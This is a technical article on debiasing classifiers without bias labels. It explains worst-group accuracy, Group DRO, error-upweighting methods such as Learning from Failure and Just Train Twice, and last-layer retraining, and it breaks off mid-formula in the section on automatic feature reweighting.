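# Can debiasing without bias labels make deployed AI models more robust?

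## What bias labels are and how debiasing is scored

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs such as photographs, X-rays or sentences into a fixed set of classes. It learns from training examples that people have marked with the correct class, called the class label. These labels don't specify which features the classifier should use. If most training photographs of water birds show water, a classifier can score well by relying mostly on the water rather than the bird, but it then misclassifies a duck in the woods. Similarly, a classifier can identify a collapsed lung on an X-ray by the chest drain a doctor has inserted to treat it.

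Debiasing methods try to reduce this dependence. A *bias source*, also called a spurious attribute or a shortcut, is a feature that predicts the class in the training data but may not do so where people later use the classifier. It need not involve prejudice, and can be something like a lake in the background. A *bias label* is an annotation that records which value of the bias source an example has, for instance "water background". Label-free debiasing uses class labels in training, as ordinary training does, but no bias labels. It often still needs bias labels at other stages.

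### The Waterbirds benchmark

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a now-standard test case. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as water birds, and all other species count as land birds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

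A *group* is the set of examples that share one class and one value of the bias source, so Waterbirds has four groups. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the four group sizes but match them to the wrong groups. The table below matches them using the 95% rule and the 56 water birds on land that Sagawa and colleagues report. The last column comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, who trained a standard image network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and tested it on each group.

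| Group | Training images | Share | Test accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Land birds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Water birds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |
| Water birds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |

A classifier that uses only the background would label 4,555 (3,498 + 1,057) of the 4,795 training images correctly, an accuracy of 95.0%, and get the other 240 wrong. A classifier that misclassified every water bird on land and nothing else would have an accuracy of 98.8% overall and 0% on that group.

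Real networks fall somewhere in between. Weighting the four accuracies in the table by each group's share of the training set gives 97.3%, the average that Liu and colleagues report. Weighting the groups equally gives 85.4% for the same network. Sagawa and colleagues introduced the convention of weighting by training share because their test set has a different mix of groups from their training set. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water so that the rare groups contain enough images to measure.

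The 4,555 images whose background points to the right class are *bias-aligned*, and the 240 whose background points to the wrong class are *bias-conflicting*. *Bias-neutral* examples lack the cue. Waterbirds has none, though Kirichenko and colleagues made some by putting the birds on a plain grey background.

### Average loss, worst-group accuracy and Group DRO

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It picks the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the training set, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. With $n$ training examples, of which $n_g$ belong to group $g$, the average splits up by group:

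$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss within group $g$. Water birds on land have a weight of 56/4,795 in the sum, a little over 1%, so a model can do badly on them while barely increasing its objective.

The usual score for debiasing therefore drops the weights and keeps only the lowest group. For a classifier $f$ with accuracy $\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$ on the test examples of group $g$, worst-group accuracy is

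$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\ \mathrm{Acc}_g(f),\qquad \mathrm{Acc}_g(f)=\frac{1}{m_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

where $m_g$ is the number of test examples in the group and the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the network in the table it is 72.6%.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, applies the same idea to training. It looks for the parameters that minimise the largest group loss, $\max_g L_g(\theta)$, instead of the average loss. The algorithm keeps one weight per group, raises the weights of groups whose loss is high, and scales each training update by the weight of the example's group, so it needs a bias label for every training example. A large network can fit all its training images, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves little to minimise. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO worked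 well only when they also stopped the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large network weights or by ending training early. With tuning, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.4%, against 63.7% for ERM, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

Later papers use Group DRO as the supervised reference. Liu and colleagues treated it as an upper bound on the performance of methods that don't use bias labels in training. That bound no longer seems to hold, at least on Waterbirds, where *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.1% for a method it describes as using no bias labels in training or validation.

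All such comparisons need care because the ERM baseline can change with the training settings. The 63.7% figure and the 72.6% in the table come from the same network architecture and data, with slightly different training settings. The gap of about nine points is as large as many published improvements. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the data, ERM scored only 6.7%, though its average accuracy was still 93.8%.

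The score also depends on how researchers define the groups. Li and colleagues tested one ERM model for recognising emotion in recorded speech, with groups defined by emotion and the speaker's age. Its worst-group accuracy was 62.5% when they divided the speakers into two age bands and 52.6% when they used four.

A model with high worst-group accuracy can still do poorly on other measures. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models and found that those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. In diagnosis, that could mean fewer missed patients in the worst-performing group but more false alarms.

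### Three more benchmarks

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, of which 162,770 are used for training. The task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, the bias source is the person's sex, and the smallest group is the 1,387 blond men.

MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The bias source is the words "no", "never", "nobody" and "nothing", which often appear in contradictions in the training data. The smallest group consists of 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains one of these words but still follows from the first.

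The task in CivilComments is to predict whether an online comment is toxic. The bias source is the mention of any of eight demographic identities. Pairing each identity with each label, toxic or non-toxic, gives 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

The scores below are those that Liu and colleagues compiled, average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second.

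| Benchmark | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% / 57.4% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

CelebA also shows that a model can be accurate on a group that conflicts with the bias. ERM correctly classifies 95.1% of women without blond hair, who conflict with the bias, but only 89.1% of blond women, who agree with it. This is probably because blond people, men and women together, make up only about 15% of the training examples.

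### Where bias labels enter

Bias labels can do three different jobs, and "without bias labels" may refer to only one of them.

In training, they shape the model itself. Group DRO is the plain case.

In model selection, researchers use bias labels to choose which model to keep. Anyone who trains a network has to choose settings such as the learning rate and the stopping time, normally by comparing scores on a validation set, which is data held back from training. If the score is worst-group accuracy, the validation set needs bias labels. Liu and colleagues tuned every method they ran this way, including their own label-free method and plain ERM. This use of labels is easy to overlook later. Li and colleagues mark ERM as using no bias labels in training or validation, but their Waterbirds and CelebA scores for it are identical to those in the table above, which Liu and colleagues obtained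 by tuning with bias labels.

The final test requires bias labels, because computing worst-group accuracy requires knowing which group each example belongs to. Every benchmark success for a label-free method therefore depends on test data that someone has labelled for bias.

These uses of bias labels can overlap. Kirichenko and colleagues retrain the last layer of a network on held-out images that they have balanced by group, so labels listed under "validation" in a comparison table are used to train part of the model. Removing the labels also doesn't always remove the information they provide. The Waterbirds validation images are evenly split between backgrounds by design, which helps some methods that never see a bias label.

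Yang and colleagues ran their comparison with bias labels in both training and validation, in validation only, and in neither. They call the last setting the hardest and the most realistic.

Debiasing without bias labels is a realistic setting because the labels are usually missing. Waterbirds needed no separate labeling because its makers chose the backgrounds, but for real data someone has to go through the examples. For CivilComments, an annotator would have to check each comment for every identity it mentions. Sometimes the bias source is a person's sex, race or religion, and a hospital or website may not hold that information or may have no right to share it.

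Biases that nobody has noticed are harder to address. Liu and colleagues concede that even a small labelled validation set requires a practitioner who already knows the spurious correlation. Li and colleagues go further and argue that a given network may not use the attribute people annotate, since networks can rely on different features depending on their architecture or even their random starting weights. Both points count against supervised debiasing, which can only correct biases that somebody has labelled. They count equally against the evaluation of label-free methods, because it too can only measure labelled biases.

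### Two meanings of "robust"

Papers call a model robust when its worst-group accuracy is high, and this does buy a real guarantee. Suppose the four Waterbirds groups turn up in new proportions $q_g$ that sum to one. The accuracy on the new mix is

$$\sum_g q_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)\ \ge\ \min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$$

so it cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, whatever the proportions. If half of the birds of each kind stood on the wrong background, with the share of water birds unchanged, the ERM network in the first table would drop from 97.3% to about 85.9%. The Group DRO model would stay at 91.4% or better, up to the error in measuring its group accuracies.

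The guarantee holds only while each group contains the same sort of images. The images in each group can look different in a new *environment*, which is another setting where people collect data, such as a different hospital, city or nature reserve. "Robust" in the second sense means that the model also does better in new environments.

A made-up example shows how a classifier can have high worst-group accuracy and still fail in a new environment. At one reserve, photographers use a long lens for 90% of water birds and 10% of land birds, whatever the background, and the long lens blurs everything behind the bird. A classifier trained there ignores whether the background is land or water. It labels a bird "water bird" when the background is blurred and "land bird" when it is sharp. It is right 90% of the time in each of the four groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 90%, which a debiasing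 paper would report as a success. At a second reserve, everyone uses a phone and nothing is blurred. The classifier now labels every bird a land bird, so its accuracy on water birds is zero. The lens was a second bias source. Labelling backgrounds would not have exposed it, but an *external test*, which uses data from an environment that supplied no training or validation data, would have.

Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish their problem from domain generalisation, in which a model is tested in a setting from which it has no training data. In their problem, the training data normally contain examples of every test group, but in very unequal numbers. Liu and colleagues left domain generalisation for future experiments.

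Three of the twelve datasets that Yang and colleagues used have test images with attributes, such as backgrounds, that never occur in training. With no bias labels in training or validation, no method they tested beat ERM on all three. For example, the last-layer retraining of Kirichenko and colleagues, adapted to balance classes where group labels were missing, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 89.0%, but it did not clearly beat ERM on any of these three datasets. It scored 74.4% against ERM's 76.8% on ImageNet photographs with altered backgrounds, slightly below ERM on the second dataset, and three points above ERM on the third, which is within the variation between training runs.

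## Methods that upweight a first model's mistakes

An ordinary network trained on Waterbirds makes many of its mistakes on birds in unusual places. One family of label-free methods uses this pattern by first training a *biased auxiliary model*, a network meant to pick up the bias. These methods then train the model that will be deployed, giving more weight to the training examples the auxiliary model got wrong. If the auxiliary model relies on the background, its mistakes will be birds on the wrong background, so those mistakes can substitute for the missing bias labels.

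Learning from Failure (2020) and Just Train Twice (2021) set the pattern for later methods, and researchers still compare newer work with them. For example, *Corner Cases* (2025) includes Just Train Twice in its experiments on the size and position of objects in photographs.

### Learning from Failure

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour in 99% of the training images, then tested on images in which every digit appeared equally often in every colour. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% for one whose training images had no link between digit and colour. A network trained to name the colour, with the digit as the source of bias, scored 99.97%. They found the same pattern in photographs of objects altered by effects such as fog or pixelation. Linking object to effect cut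 accuracy at recognising the object from 80.0% to 22.7%, but accuracy at recognising the effect fell only from 99.6% to 98.3%.

Nam and colleagues concluded that a network relies on a source of bias only when it is easier to learn than the intended feature. When the bias did harm, the training loss on bias-aligned examples soon fell to nearly zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rose at first and began to fall only later. The loss therefore separates the two kinds of example early in training.

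Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side on the same images. The biased model minimises the generalised cross-entropy loss

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p,y)=\frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$. Nam and colleagues used $q=0.7$ throughout, a value they took from earlier work and did not tune.

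The gradient of this loss, which determines how strongly each example changes the network, is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. Suppose the network gives the labelled class a probability $p_y$ of 0.9 on an easy example and 0.01 on a hard one. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to that class's score has size $1-p_y$, which is 0.1 for the easy example and 0.99 for the hard one, so the hard example has about ten times the effect. With $q=0.7$, multiplying by $p_y^{\,q}$ changes these sizes to 0.093 and 0.039, so the hard example has less than half the effect of the easy one. The biased model therefore keeps strengthening whatever rule worked first.

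The debiased model trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example has the weight

$$W=\frac{\mathrm{CE}_b}{\mathrm{CE}_b+\mathrm{CE}_d}$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_b$ and $\mathrm{CE}_d$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and debiased models on that example. Suppose a duck on a lake has a loss of 0.05 under the biased model and 0.5 under the debiased one. Its weight is 0.05/0.55, or 0.09. A duck in the woods with losses of 3.0 and 1.0 has a weight of 3.0/4.0, or 0.75, about eight times as much. The weights change as training proceeds, and Nam and colleagues smooth the losses over time to keep training stable. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) proposes a different weight that does without such smoothing.

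On the coloured digits, the method raised accuracy on the balanced test from 50.3% to 74.0%, compared with 71.3% for Group DRO, which had the bias labels. This gain depended on the unusual loss. With ordinary cross-entropy in the biased model, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than without debiasing, because that model also learned something about the shapes of the digits. On CelebA hair colour, mean accuracy over the four groups rose from 70.3% to 84.2%, close to Group DRO's 85.4%. The gain was smaller for detecting heavy make-up, where accuracy on the bias-conflicting groups rose from 33.8% to 45.5%.

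Other researchers have had less success with the method. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, measured its accuracy at 61.9% on coloured digits with the same 1% of bias-conflicting images. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, grouped the digits into five classes and made 99.5% of the images bias-aligned. The method's worst-group accuracy was 0%, and its average accuracy was 25.0%, compared with 20.1% for ERM.

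### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues dropped the special loss and the parallel training. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop after $T$ passes through the data, before it can memorise everything.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. This is the error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set in which each member of $E$ appears $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once.
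4. Train the final model on this new set in the ordinary way.

The final model therefore minimises

$$\sum_{i} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $i$, and the weight $w_i$ is $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ for members of $E$ and 1 for all other examples. With $\lambda_{\text{up}}=1$ this is plain ERM. Using their bias-labelled validation images, Liu and colleagues settled on 60 passes and a factor of 100 for Waterbirds, and one pass and a factor of 50 for CelebA.

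The error set stays fixed through the final training run, whereas Learning from Failure keeps revising its weights. This difference seems to matter. Liu and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 77.1% on Waterbirds when they recomputed the error set every 10 passes, and 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50.

Their main results are below, with average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second. They also ran Learning from Failure, which Nam and colleagues had not tried on Waterbirds.

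| Method | Bias labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 97.3% / 72.6% | 95.6% / 47.2% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 91.2% / 78.0% | 85.1% / 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 93.3% / 86.7% | 88.0% / 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 93.5% / 91.4% | 92.9% / 88.9% |

Just Train Twice closes 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO on Waterbirds and 81% on CelebA. These gains look solid, since Zhang and colleagues reran the method and got 83.8% and 81.5%. But it lowers average accuracy considerably. On CelebA, the overall error rate nearly triples, from 4.4% to 12.0%. Group DRO reaches a higher worst-group accuracy with an error rate of 7.1%.

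### What the error set contains

These gains are supposed to arise because the error set collects the bias-conflicting examples. Liu and colleagues checked this using the bias labels withheld from training. They report that the error set for Waterbirds contains 87.5% of the water birds on land, and that these make up 19.1% of the set. They also report how over-represented each other group is. These rates imply an error set of about 257 images. The table shows the approximate make-up of this set and of the training set after each error-set image is repeated 100 times.

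| Group | Training images | In the error set | After upweighting | Share after upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 56 | 49 | 4,900 | 16% |
| Land birds on water | 184 | 68 | 6,900 | 23% |
| Water birds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,500 | 48% |
| Land birds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,900 | 13% |

The error set is a poor list of bias-conflicting images, because more than half of it is bias-aligned and it misses nearly two-thirds of the land birds on water. Upweighting it does weaken the link between bird and background, which then match in 61% of the training examples instead of 95%. But it also raises the share of water birds from 23% of the examples to 64%.

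The change in class balance accounts for part of the gain. When Liu and colleagues removed the water birds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they used the true bias labels to upweight only the bias-conflicting images, it reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, although this should be the ideal version of the method if its purpose is to find bias conflicts. They suggest that the first model's errors also include more of the rarer class, which needs extra weight too. Simple class balancing is therefore a useful comparison for any such method, and they note that it does about as well as Group DRO on CivilComments.

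### Testing the shared assumption

According to *Just Mix Once* (Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues, 2022), these methods assume that minority examples are difficult to model, so a network often misclassifies them early in training. Upweighting the misclassified examples helps with debiasing only if four conditions hold, each of which can fail separately: the bias is easier to learn than the intended feature, the first model learns the bias and little else, its mistakes are mostly on bias-conflicting examples, and giving those mistakes extra weight teaches the final model the intended feature.

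The experiments in which Nam and colleagues swapped the tasks are good evidence that ease of learning matters, and the effect also appears in medical images. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) reports experiments on X-rays whose source correlated with the diagnosis. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned to recognise the source, while a network trained to recognise the source showed almost no sign of learning the diagnosis.

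However, a practitioner can't tell in advance from these experiments which features are easy to learn. Nam and colleagues inferred that colour was easier than shape from the damage it did to the model's performance. They say the user must judge, yes or no, whether the bias is easier to learn than the intended feature, which takes less work than labelling every image. But someone who doesn't know what the bias is can hardly make that judgement. If the bias is weak, or about as hard to learn as the intended feature, the auxiliary model may learn both, and its mistakes are then little help in identifying the bias.

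Even a bias that is easy to learn is useful only if the auxiliary model stops training at the right point. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) explains that the error set in Just Train Twice approaches the whole training set if the first run is too short and the empty set if it is too long. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got high worst-group accuracy with 40 to 60 passes over the training data and lower accuracy outside that range. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) connects this sensitivity to memorisation, since a large network can fit the minority examples one by one, without learning what they have in common, so they no longer show up as mistakes.

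Verifying that the auxiliary model has learned the bias is also hard. Zhang and colleagues report that the first model in their own method predicts the background on Waterbirds with 94.7% accuracy, and the person's sex on CelebA with 84.0%. The Waterbirds figure is weak evidence, because the bird and the background match in 95.0% of the training images. A model that ignored the background and classified every bird correctly would also appear to predict the background in 95.0% of those images. Only the mismatched images can distinguish a background classifier from a bird classifier, and finding them requires bias labels.

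### Wrong labels look like bias conflicts

A network can get an example wrong because the image is blurred, the bird is unusual, or the class label is wrong. Wrong class labels are the most damaging. If annotators gave the wrong class label to 5% of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, there would be about 240 such images, as many as there are bias-conflicting images.

Suppose the auxiliary model is ideal and predicts from the background alone. If the label errors are spread evenly, about 228 of the wrongly labelled images show a bird on its usual background, such as a duck on a lake with the label "land bird". The auxiliary model predicts "water bird", which disagrees with the label, so the image enters the error set. The error set also includes another 228 images with correct labels and unusual backgrounds, which it is meant to capture. The remaining 12 bias-conflicting images are left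 out because their wrong labels match their backgrounds. Half of the error set is therefore wrongly labelled.

With an upweighting factor of 100, wrong labels grow from 5% of the training examples to 46%. In the error set, the bird matches the label only half the time, while the background always indicates the opposite class. A final model could match 91% of the labels in the new training set by calling every bird on water a land bird and every bird on land a water bird, but only 54% by classifying the birds correctly. Real auxiliary models don't follow the background this consistently, and tuning on clean validation data would favour a smaller factor, but the calculation shows that the method can fail badly even when the auxiliary model is perfectly biased.

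Learning from Failure takes its generalised cross-entropy loss from work on training with noisy labels, where the loss reduces the influence of hard examples because their labels may be wrong. Learning from Failure instead uses the loss to find hard examples, then increases their influence on a second network. Nam and colleagues note that networks also learn randomly labelled examples late. A high loss alone can't show whether an example is a valuable exception or a mistake, so someone has to look at it, which is feasible with an error set of a few hundred images. Nam and colleagues suggest that examining the hard examples could also reveal unsuspected biases.

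An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of how sensitive the upweighting is to noise. They used the five-class digits, where 0.5% of the images are bias-conflicting. They replaced the auxiliary model's predictions with the true colours, then changed each colour to a random one with probability $p$. The class labels stayed correct, so this is a milder problem than the one above. Worst-group accuracy for Just Train Twice was 78.4% without noise, 70.2% at $p=0.01$, 53.8% at $p=0.1$ and 43.6% at $p=0.25$. Even 1% noise puts more bias-aligned images into the error set than there are bias-conflicting images.

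Later methods can have the same problem. The method in *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (2024) picks the 100 training images with the highest loss under a biased model, treats them as bias-conflicting, and generates new images based on them. If a dataset contains wrong labels, mislabeled images could easily be among those 100.

### Repairs to the second stage

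Upweighting also can't add variety to the training data. Repeating 49 images of water birds on land a hundred times still leaves only 49 distinct images, which a large network can memorise. Lee and colleagues tested how much this matters by using the true bias labels to vary separately how many bias-conflicting images the training set contained and how often training drew on them. The last two columns give accuracy on balanced test images.

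| Bias-conflicting share of training set | Bias-conflicting share of each batch | Coloured digits | Altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 83.8% | 47.0% |
| 5% | 1% | 78.0% | 36.7% |
| 1% | 50% | 67.2% | 33.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 49.9% | 24.0% |

Upweighting bias-conflicting images helps in both training sets, but models do better when training draws rarely on a larger collection of these images than when it constantly repeats a smaller one. Lee and colleagues attribute this to diversity. Their experiment doesn't separate diversity from number, since the 5% set has five times as many bias-conflicting images, but under either explanation the scarcity of these images limits what reweighting can do.

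Disentangled feature augmentation creates bias-conflicting examples inside the network. Two encoders each turn an image into a list of numbers. One trains on the generalised cross-entropy loss and should capture the bias, such as colour. The other trains with weights like those of Learning from Failure and should capture the intended feature, such as shape. The method then swaps the bias numbers between images, so the shape of a red 3 combined with the colour of a blue 7 acts as a blue 3. Swapping must begin only after the encoders have separated the two features. On the coloured digits, with 1% bias-conflicting images, the method scored 81.7% when swapping began after 10,000 training steps. It scored 72.3% when swapping began immediately, slightly worse than the 74.0% it scored without swapping.

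On digits, Lee and colleagues' 81.7% is 20 points higher than the 61.9% they report for Learning from Failure. On photographs of faces, where the task was to tell young from old and the source of bias was sex, the gain was under two points (63.9% against 62.2%). The large gain on digits may be partly due to a weak baseline. *SelecMix* (2022), which reports accuracy on the bias-conflicting digits alone, puts the two methods less than five points apart, at 76.1% and 71.4%.

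Giannone and colleagues also replace repetition, but with a simpler method. It blends an example from the error set with an example of the same class from outside it, in proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, and keeps the class label. For example, blending an image of a duck in the woods with one of a duck on a lake produces a duck with a background between the two, so the final model sees a range of backgrounds.

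Zhang and colleagues found that a network trained with Just Train Twice still carries some information about the background in its representation, the list of numbers it computes just before its final layer. The second stage of their method, Correct-N-Contrast, changes this representation directly. For a water bird that the first model called "water bird", it pulls the representation toward those of other water birds that the first model called "land bird", which are probably on land. It also pushes the representation away from those of land birds that the first model called "water bird", which are probably on water. The final model learns to classify at the same time.

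They support this with a bound. Write $A(y)$ for the largest average distance between the representations of two groups in class $y$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_{\text{worst}}(y)-L_{\text{avg}}(y)\ \le\ B\,C_1\,A(y)+\max_{g}\ C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

Here $L_{\text{worst}}(y)$ and $L_{\text{avg}}(y)$ are the worst-group and average losses within the class, $B$ and $C_1$ limit how sharply the final layer and the loss can change, $C_2$ is the largest possible loss, $k$ is the number of groups in the class and $n_g$ is the size of group $g$. Bringing the groups closer together shrinks the first term. The second term depends only on the data and is large for small groups. For the 56 water birds on land, with two groups and $\delta=0.05$, it is 0.73 times the largest possible loss. The bound therefore explains why bringing the groups closer together can help,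 but it guarantees very little on Waterbirds.

The experiments are more persuasive. Correct-N-Contrast had a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA. These were about five and seven points above Just Train Twice in the same comparison, and average accuracy was slightly higher too. The method still depends on the first model's predictions. When Zhang and colleagues ignored them and chose the pairs by class alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 62.3%, level with ERM. Correct-N-Contrast tolerates errors in those predictions somewhat better than Just Train Twice does. In the noise experiment, its worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 53.2%, while Just Train Twice's fell from 78.4% to 43.6%. On CivilComments it had no advantage, with a worst-group accuracy of 68.9% against 69.3% for Just Train Twice and an average accuracy more than nine points lower.

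### Repairs to the auxiliary model

Other successors try to make the auxiliary model more biased. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) reports that even a few bias-conflicting examples interfere with learning the bias. Its method briefly trains a preliminary biased model, discards the examples on which that model has low confidence, and trains the auxiliary model mainly on the rest.

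*Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) replaces the single auxiliary model with a committee. Its members all use the generalised cross-entropy loss but differ in their training data and parameters, and their combined output determines where the final model should agree with them. The method therefore depends less on the quirks of one network, but it is unlikely to help much with wrong labels. If every member has learned the same easy cue, they will all reject a wrongly labelled image that contradicts it, just as they reject a genuine exception.

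## Methods that correct the features of a trained model

Just Train Twice discards its first network after collecting its mistakes. This may be wasteful, because a network that relies on the background has often learned to recognise the bird as well. Kirichenko and colleagues found that such a network's errors come mainly from its last layer, which gives the background too much weight. Several later methods therefore keep the trained network and correct its features, its last layer or both.

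### Deep feature reweighting

The *features* of an image are the numbers in the representation that the network's encoder computes. For each class, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. The network predicts the class with the highest total.

To find which part caused the problem, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They tested each network on the usual images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

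| Training images | Usual test images | Grey test images |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any birds on the wrong background scores 38.4% on the usual images but 94.0% on grey backgrounds, so its features must contain most of what it needs to tell the birds apart. However, the network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds and could not have linked water with water birds, yet it scores just 75.2% on the usual images. Unfamiliar scenery alone can apparently lower worst-group accuracy about as much as a bias does.

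Kirichenko and colleagues also report that the network's score for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose a water bird contributes +1 and a land bird −1, a water background contributes +2 and a land background −2, and the network answers "water bird" when the total is positive. A duck in the woods has a total of −1, so the network gets it wrong. On a grey background that contributes nothing, the duck's total is +1, and the network gets it right. If retraining shrinks the background's contribution to ±0.5, the duck in the woods has a total of +0.5, and the network gets it right there too.

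Deep feature reweighting (DFR) does this kind of retraining. It freezes the encoder and uses logistic regression to fit a new last layer to the features of held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. The background doesn't predict the class in these images, so giving it weight doesn't improve the new layer's fit. Kirichenko and colleagues got much better results with held-out images than with the original training images.

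*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out that DFR needs a small dataset that the bias doesn't affect, and that producing one normally takes bias labels. But several methods that don't need bias labels build on DFR's central finding, that the intended feature survives ordinary training.

That finding has limits. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested images made of two pictures, one above the other. The upper picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the source of bias. The lower picture determined the class, and in three versions of the experiment it showed one of two other digits, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the upper picture matched the class in every training image, the trained model's worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still recover the class with high accuracy for digits and clothes, but not for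 cars and trucks. When the upper picture matched the class in 99% or 95% of training images, a new last layer came close to the best achievable accuracy in all three versions. A model is therefore most likely to learn the intended feature poorly when that feature is much harder to learn than the bias and the training data contain no exceptions to the bias.

The Waterbirds networks also started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and this pretraining may have supplied useful bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other datasets without it.

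### Clustering within classes

Without bias labels, a method has to find the rare groups some other way, such as by looking at the model's features. If water birds on land have different features from water birds on water, the two groups may form separate clusters within the water bird class.

GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues proposed in 2020, clusters the examples in each class and treats the clusters as groups for distributionally robust optimisation, so estimated groups replace the bias labels that Group DRO needs. Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, start the same way but weight the clusters differently. They trained a network to classify hair colour on CelebA for 100 epochs and found that non-blond men were close together in its feature space, as were blond women, although the network was never given labels for sex.

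GEORGE considers only how high a cluster's average loss is. Seo and colleagues also take its size into account. Each example in cluster $k$ has the weight

$$\omega_k=\frac{\bar{\ell}_k}{N_k}$$

where $\bar{\ell}_k$ is the cluster's average loss under the model in training and $N_k$ is its number of examples. The weights of all $N_k$ examples add up to $\bar{\ell}_k$, so a cluster of 50 images has as much total weight as a cluster of 5,000 with the same average loss. A small cluster that the model already classifies well gets little weight.

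For blond hair on CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 41.0% to 82.5%, compared with 87.9% for Group DRO. Seo and colleagues also tested other facial attributes, again with sex as the bias source. For pale skin, worst-group accuracy rose from 36.6% to 88.6%, slightly above Group DRO. For heavy make-up, it rose from 17.4% to only 39.8%, and Group DRO reached only 21.4%. Even a method that uses bias labels can therefore fail badly on a benchmark that differs from the popular blond-hair one only in the attribute being predicted.

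Clustering can also group images by the wrong differences. Photographs of water birds differ in species, pose and lighting as well as background, and any of these may produce the clearest clusters. Li and colleagues note that GEORGE depends on the biased network's features separating the groups. GEORGE and the method of Seo and colleagues also still train a second network after finding the clusters.

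### Automatic feature reweighting

Automatic feature reweighting, or AFR, combines DFR's last-layer retraining with upweighting mistakes. It trains an ordinary network on 80% of the training data and holds out the other 20% for retraining. The network can fit its own training images almost perfectly, but it still does worse on rare groups among the held-out images. AFR therefore doesn't need to stop the first run early, unlike Just Train Twice, which is sensitive to when that run stops.

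Let $\hat p_i$ be the probability that the trained network gives to the correct class of held-out example $i$. The example's weight is

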